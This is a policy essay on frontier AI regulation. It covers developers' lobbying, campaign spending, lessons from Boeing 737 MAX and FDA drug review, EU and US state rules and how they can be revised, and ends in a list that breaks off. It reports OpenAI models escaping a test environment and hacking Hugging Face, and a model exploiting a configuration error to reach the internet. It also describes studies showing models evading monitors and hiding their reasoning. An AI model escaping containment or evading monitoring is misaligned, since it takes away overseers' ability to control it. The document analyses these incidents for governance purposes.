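In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had already agreed to both, so its existing commitments would have counted as compliance. The next month Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic already did. Neither proposal would have required much change from the company that supported it.

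In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. The bill would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

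The draft would also have been hard to tighten. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI but never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only Congress could have made the rules stricter. The FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, also overrides state laws but does set standards for evaluators.

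Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns, but also says the company had been targeted by a "capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. A company that fears arbitrary orders has a reason to limit the government's power to block models even if it doesn't want to freeze safety standards, and the draft's wording doesn't show which motive mattered more. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security and loss of containment.

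After the criticism, Anthropic said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it. On 30 November its chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. Amodei now wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and says complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

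Amodei's version would be much easier to tighten than the October draft, but it is an essay, while Congress could have enacted the draft. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't.

OpenAI says it wants "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and has endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors.

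### Campaign spending

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, mostly opposed stricter state rules, while Anthropic gave to Public First, which supported them.

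These two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI groups lost in the general election.

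Stigler's theory treats an industry as having one interest, which doesn't describe this spending well. The split among donors fits Salop and Scheffman's theory better, since rules can help one developer against another. But the donors would also split if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as the measurement. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally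 likely continuations.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Depending on these details, the proposal could turn out to be much stricter than OpenAI's present practice or no stricter at all.

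Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on this measure. It covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan argues that it therefore misses much of what makes models capable, could easily be gamed by companies, and would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This resembles the diesel problem, where carmakers met a stricter limit on a test that left out most real driving.

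Critics can reasonably suspect both companies of wanting rules that only rich developers can afford, because documenting safeguards at every threshold would cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue. But a limit on capability is poorly suited to holding back rivals, since it binds whichever company reaches it first and lets the others catch up.

The companies argue in their defence that a common rule lets each of them take more safety measures without falling behind competitors. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI also says that pausing its most capable models in September 2026 had "a real competitive cost".

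Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion without extra safeguards. Safeguards cost each adopter $1 billion, and a developer that adopts them alone also loses $3 billion of profit to the other. Each developer values the reduction in risk at $1.5 billion if one of them adopts safeguards and $3 billion if both do.

| | Value to developer A | Value to developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 10 | 10 |
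| Only A adopts | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Both adopt | 12 | 12 |

If two established firms each do better by skipping safeguards, whatever the other does, but both prefer a rule that binds them both, they would lobby for that rule. It would benefit them and also make people safer.

Two developers that put no value on safety would oppose the common rule because they would get only 9 each under it. They would support it if it also drove out smaller competitors and brought them, say, $2 billion more each, for a total of 11. Exempting small firms would bring them back to 9, while the developers that care about safety would still get 12. Whether a company still supports a rule after legislators exempt small firms is therefore better evidence of its motive than how much it stands to gain.

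## The regulator's staff, expertise and independence

Even a rule that the largest companies support needs someone outside those companies to apply it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had decades of experience and the legal power to refuse any aircraft, but when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, it did not fully understand some of the plane's software. That software contributed to two crashes within five months of each other, which killed 346 people.

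A regulator needs enough reviewers, technical skill, access to the evidence, independence from the firms it regulates, and legal power to refuse. It can easily have some of these without the others. Under the 1938 drug law, for example, capable FDA reviewers could lose the chance to refuse a drug by running out of time. A legislature can grant a power in one vote, but skill takes years to build. Hiring experts can also make a regulator less independent, because the people who know a technology best have often worked for the companies that make it, or hope to.

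Supporters of weak safety-case requirements expect reviewing to build the regulator's capacity. That will happen only if reviewers are paid, stay in the job, and find out when they were wrong. A team that hires ten people a year will level off at 40 if a quarter of its staff leave each year. If half leave, it will level off at 20, and its average reviewer will have half as much experience. Feedback is probably the hardest condition to meet for frontier AI, because a reviewer who wrongly accepts a claim about a rare catastrophe will usually see nothing go wrong.

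### An approval dating from 1967

The FAA certified the first 737 in December 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing was competing with a new Airbus and wanted pilots to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

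Under the FAA's changed-product rule, a manufacturer that significantly modifies an approved aircraft has to meet current regulations for whatever the change affects. It can ask for an exception if the change does not affect the area in question, or if compliance would add little to safety or be impractical. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and its predecessor. In July 2012 the FAA decided that current regulations applied, and Boeing asked for several exceptions.

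One of them concerned warnings to pilots. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a display that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the 737's older warnings would not meet the latest regulation. It argued that installing the modern display would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA accepted the argument. The committee thinks the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

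An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, and that the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects or how pilots would cope with them. Medical device clearance has a similar gap, although the aviation rule is stricter as written because it starts from current standards and requires the manufacturer to justify each exception.

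### What the FAA knew about the new software

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions and risk a stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

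The FAA delegates much of its certification work to Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, who check designs on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft, and the FAA does not have to hire them, but it then depends on them to report problems with their employer's product.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find |
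| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and training | No sign that the representative who agreed to this told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
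| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight | The representative did not pass them on |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second result. Boeing told the committee it had no duty to share the documents recording that result, and the committee accepts that not all of the omissions broke FAA rules. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure".

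The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so some readers may suspect bias against an agency run by the other party, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about MCAS. The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

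### Two crashes and the 2020 law

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the plane crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The crash gave the FAA the feedback that regulators of rare risks usually lack. The agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS again, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the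 EU and Canada had done so.

The MAX grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and requires the FAA to approve the individual representatives who act on the FAA's behalf. The law also required the FAA, after two years, to refuse to approve any new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the MAX fleet.

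Implementation has been slow but substantial. An expert panel required by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the representatives, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through pay. In June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One was that the FAA update the changed-product rule, under which it had approved the MAX, to deal better with new technology and exceptions.

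In September 2025 the FAA partly restored delegation by letting Boeing's staff resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft. The agency had issued all of them itself since 2019.

### Drug reviewers paid for by fees

A regulator can grow quickly when it has a reliable source of money, as the FDA's drug review staff did in the 1990s. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewing their products, and the FDA commits to deadlines in return. The first goals were 12 months for most standard applications and six for priority ones. The fees paid for about 600 more staff in the first five years. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

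However, the money mostly built capacity to approve drugs. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, which is how reviewers learn of their mistakes. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

The effect of the deadlines on drug safety is still disputed. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012, and some evidence that deadlines cut short the final discussions. Reviewers may also finish the hardest applications last, which could explain part of the difference.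 The GAO compared withdrawals before and after the 1992 law, but its results depended on which years it included.

Even if the deadlines caused some harm, the law may have done more good than harm overall. Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This result does not carry over to an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, because the benefits of speed would be very different.

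Companies owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. But the fee programme lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The FDA pays many of its reviewers from these fees and can hardly risk losing the money, so this sunset clause gives the regulated companies some influence over the agency.

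### Where the drug model fits AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it can go ahead. The power to refuse also improves the evidence, because a regulator usually wants more proof than the company would have collected for itself, and a company that will need approval for its next product has a reason to stay on good terms. Legal power can therefore give a regulator access to information that it might never get if it could only comment.

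They argue that frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work for medicines:

| What drug approval relies on | The difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | Further training or new surrounding software can change a model's risk after review |
| Known harms that occur often enough to measure | Some of the worst harms have never happened, and nobody can assign them a reliable probability |
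| Tests that the regulator can observe | Developers share little, and models may behave better in tests than in use |
| Little danger from products still in development | Someone could steal a model before its release |
| Firms that can't easily hide what they make | Cheaper training or a move abroad could put developers out of sight |

The last difficulty is less serious as long as training a frontier model takes huge data centres that only a few companies can afford. A safety case helps a little with the first difficulty, since the developer has to say what the case covers, although DeepMind's case left this unclear. The lack of reliable measurements is harder to get around, because a veto is of limited use to reviewers who cannot tell whether the evidence is good.

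Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop from its weak start, and they suggest that regulators could learn from lighter AI rules in a similar way. But they find no general tendency for regulation to improve, and warn that the worst harms might occur before regulators learn. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation of frontier AI, but it also lists preparations that should come first.

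### Staff and powers of the AI bodies

The EU's AI Office, unlike its British and American counterparts, can block a frontier model. According to RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers do not need its permission to release a model, so the Office has to find a problem before it acts.

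The European Commission's AI Office has few safety staff. It employs more than 140 people, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The research group Pour Demain considers the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

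The regulator's access is also incomplete. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

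The UK AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the EU's safety unit but no comparable legal power. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of about £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Both test models by agreement with developers, so a developer that dislikes their findings can release the model anyway and refuse access next time. This gives the testers a reason to avoid offending developers.

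Reviewing safety cases properly would take many more people. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months for a single argument. If a full safety case contains five such arguments, and six developers each submit four cases a year, reviewing them all in the same depth would take 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 480 person-months a year. That is 40 people working full time, roughly the size of the EU's whole safety unit. A regulator short of staff would be tempted to let the developers' own employees do most of the reviewing, as the FAA did, and those employees would then gain most of the experience.

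## The first requirements for frontier AI and how they can be revised

No government yet requires a developer to get a safety case approved before releasing a frontier model. The European Union comes closest, because developers who sign its code of practice have to argue in writing that each model's risks are acceptable. California and New York mostly require disclosure. Companies have set the strictest tests themselves and can change them at will.

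### What developers have to do now

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. These developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its most serious risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so most leading developers follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

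A developer that signs the EU's code of practice writes a safety framework explaining how it will judge risk, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report is effectively a safety case, in which the developer must justify its claim that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer can release the model before the AI Office accepts the report, but since August 2026 the office has been able to order changes or take a model off the market.

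Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This exemption should do less harm than the one for American coal plants, because developers will have retired most of those models by then. But old models can also reduce what the code requires for new ones. A developer can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if a new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". A model can qualify as a reference partly because it was already on the market when the code came out.

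This resembles the predicate in American medical device law, though the code is stricter. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, so the most advanced models should not qualify. A newer model can become a reference only after a full assessment, which should prevent long chains of predicates like those behind surgical mesh.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it exempts smaller developers, according to TensorFeed. A large developer has to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The state can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but no official decides whether the framework is good enough.

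New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but requires faster incident reporting and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stronger, because it banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and model the text on California's law. She said this would create a common benchmark for the leading technology states. The benefit of doing what others do is one of Pierson's conditions for path dependence, and here it locked in the weaker of the two approaches.

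| Requirement | What the developer produces | Who judges it | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | An argument that the risks are acceptable | The AI Office | The AI Office, usually after release |
| California's SB 53 | A public framework and model reports | Nobody judges the safety; the state can sue over broken promises | Nobody outside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Nobody outside the company |
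| OpenAI's policy | Evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and now safety cases | An internal advisory group | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind's policy | A safety case for models that reach certain capability thresholds | An internal governance body | Google's own executives |
| Anthropic's policy | Regular risk reports | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases | Anthropic's leadership |

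OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, shows how the company policies work. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

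In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address its legal duties in California and Europe. According to the framework, the older policy remains the foundation and includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

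SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so promises that OpenAI makes in a different document are probably harder to enforce. Dickens worried that under weak laws, companies would publish frameworks that demand little of them. A reasonable defence, though, is that companies would write down fewer internal precautions if every one became a legal duty.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

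Most company policies include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards, along with a protocol for updating the policy that could be used to withdraw that commitment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both provisions.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped the commitment to pause alone. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It replaced the commitment with a public safety roadmap, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review in some circumstances.

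The policy therefore lost some of its power to block but demanded more evidence. Anthropic gave the reason one would expect from the earlier example of two competing developers. But the competition already existed when Anthropic made the promise, so critics can fairly ask what the promise was worth. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 cited the decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

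It is hard to say how much the change reduced safety. Anthropic is not known to have paused under the old rule, and it might have found a reason not to pause when the rule required it. The risk reports give outsiders something to check several times a year, but the change would look better if outsiders could act on a bad report.

### OpenAI extends its rules to training

OpenAI's revisions in 2026 mostly tightened its safety requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed its tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted network access and permissions across its research systems, paused its largest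 planned reinforcement learning run, and began to rewrite its safety rules.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI itself made this judgement and decided which safeguards would make release acceptable.

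*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training the same month. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

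These changes extended OpenAI's rules beyond release to also cover everything that happens before it, and increased the evidence they require. Two days earlier, OpenAI had also made review somewhat more independent. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

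OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach in about a month, whereas the NRC took a year to issue its first orders after Fukushima. But OpenAI was tightening its own rules after its own accidents. It did not have to satisfy a court or persuade a legislature, and it could loosen the rules just as quickly.

### Europe postpones some of its rules

In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to delay parts of the AI Act (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). Member states gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The delays apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not to the duties on frontier models.

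| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on tools that make fake nude images of people | None | December 2026 |

Parliament said it wanted to prevent legal uncertainty. Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following technical standards, which did not yet exist. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

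Critics disagree about whether the delay went too far or not far enough. Civil society groups attacked the wider package of digital changes as a retreat on fundamental rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time without fixing the law.

Raposo is right that the text is mostly intact, so this loosening of coverage is temporary, but it could easily happen again. If many standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for another delay. The FDA's lack of performance standards for devices caused a similar problem after 1976.

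The missing standards also affect frontier models, though less visibly. Under the Act, developers can rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard replaces it. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write that standard. It presents the code as a comparable tool, but only a harmonised standard gives developers a legal presumption of compliance. The first high-risk standard took 41 months from the original request. At that pace, a standard for frontier models requested today would arrive in May 2030. The code is a stopgap with no replacement under way, as the Barnett formula was when it began.

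### Who can revise the rules

The AI Office can change the European requirements without a new act of Parliament. It must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. The Commission can also change the computing threshold for systemic risk, unless Parliament or the member states object within a few months, a procedure similar to the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. An evaluation of the whole Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. If any of these reviews produces no changes, the existing rules continue.

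But developers who signed the code can leave it. They would still have to comply with the Act, and they would have to persuade the AI Office that their alternative method of complying was as good. A much stricter revision of the code could therefore lose signatories, which gives the largest signatories some of the influence of a veto player.

California has a weaker mechanism. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, such as which models count as frontier models, but the legislature can ignore the recommendation. Large developers must review their own frameworks annually. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework also requires an update if a model's capabilities change materially. This is more useful than a fixed date because changes in capability are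 what make the rule obsolete.

The computing thresholds show why safety requirements need regular review. If developers use more computing to train models each year, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models, which could include many harmless ones. But developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold.

### Attempts to override state law

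Congress could stop the states from revising their rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order does not repeal the state laws, and Congress has not passed a law that does.

A federal law's effect on later tightening depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum for state requirements. Some states could keep OSHA's stricter chemical limits after 1992 because federal law lets states run their own workplace safety programmes if they are at least as effective as the federal one. A federal AI law that set a maximum would remove that option, so states could not tighten the requirements even if Congress failed to update them for 20 years.

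The case for one national rule is fair, since a developer can hardly train a different model for each state. A national rule that overrides state laws can still be easy to tighten if it gives an agency the power to raise the standard. But an override combined with a standard that only Congress can change, as in Anthropic's October draft, would be hard to undo.

OpenAI expects the federal rules it supports to change. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, proposes "establishing consensus safeguards today, learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". This is the argument for weak first requirements, made by a company that would have to follow them. The proposal commits OpenAI to very little until a bill specifies who would strengthen the rules.

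### How far models advance between reviews

A review every two years would be frequent for a nuclear plant. For AI it depends on how fast models improve. If some measure of capability doubles every D months, and regulators revise a rule every T months, then the measure goes through T ÷ D doublings between revisions and grows by a factor of:

growth between revisions = 2^(T ÷ D)

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. METR, which runs similar tests on software tasks, has found a doubling time closer to four months for recent models. Both estimates are roughly a year old, and the doubling times could be shorter now.

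| Time between revisions | Example | Growth if D = 8 months | Growth if D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic's risk reports, at their most frequent | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | California's review of definitions | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | The EU code, at its least frequent | 8 times | 64 times |
| 4 years | The general evaluation of the EU Act | 64 times | 4,096 times |

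Suppose the AI Office writes a rule for models that can do two hours of expert work on their own. If the amount of work they can do doubles every eight months, they will be able to do 16 hours of it two years later. If it doubles every four months, they will be able to do 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Finishing a review and applying the result would take additional time. If that adds a year, models will be able to do about 45 hours of work instead of 16 at the slower rate.

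A model that can work 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous, and some rules stay relevant much longer than others. The code's duty to justify a model's risks as acceptable applies to any model because it sets a goal. A list of required tests or a description of adequate security is likely to go out of date within one or two doublings of how long models can work.

Legislators can also act faster than their review schedules require. The Commission proposed the delays to the AI Act in November 2025 and won approval for them seven months later, which is less than one doubling time on AISI's estimate. This is not very reassuring, since the urgent change was a postponement, but it shows that a slow review clause is not the only reason European rules are slow to tighten.

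### A safety argument that weakens without changing

A safety case can also go out of date while its text and the rule behind it stay the same. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, called a chain of thought. A developer can have a second model monitor this text and stop the first if it seems to be planning something harmful. The safety argument is that a model needs to reason in writing to do anything complicated, so the monitor will catch any complicated harmful plan.

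Each step of that argument is getting weaker. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to oversee. AISI then tracked the properties that oversight relies on in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

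AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

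OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. It finds that better text prediction and some design changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can help them control what they write. OpenAI describes its measures as imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent.

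A small decline in the share of harmful attempts a monitor catches can greatly increase the number it misses. Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a month, the agent attempts something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 runs, and the monitor catches 99 percent of the attempts. One attempt a month gets through. If the next model reveals less and the monitor catches only 90 percent, ten get through, even though the safety case's claim that a monitor reviews every run is still true.

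This is the kind of drift Hacker described, except that the developer causes it by improving its product. It also gives OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity some support that Kaplan's objections do not address. Lower perplexity is one factor that makes reasoning harder to monitor, even if perplexity is a poor measure of what a model can do.

The European code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to state in advance what would invalidate their justification. A good report would set a numerical threshold, such as a 99 percent catch rate in a specified test, and the developer would have to write a new justification if the rate fell below it. A vague condition, such as "if monitoring becomes ineffective", would let the developer keep relying on the justification long after it had stopped being valid.

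The dates of these papers will also help show whether the first AI requirements became entrenched. OpenAI has had published evidence against relying on written reasoning alone since 10 November 2026, and AISI since 2 December. A reviewer who accepts the same argument a year from now, with no better evidence, will not be able to claim that its weakness was unknown.

### Whether AI safety cases have already settled into a bad form

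Feakins and colleagues think companies and governments are building on the wrong idea of what an AI safety case is. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs when the model is finished, to justify releasing it.

Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer tends to argue that a model is safe because testing found nothing bad. In a through-life case, it would also have to explain what it had done about dangerous material in the training data, or why it had chosen a design whose reasoning is hard to read.

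They have several more specific complaints:

- An influential template for cyber risks supports one claim directly with evidence, and leaves out the argument that should connect them.
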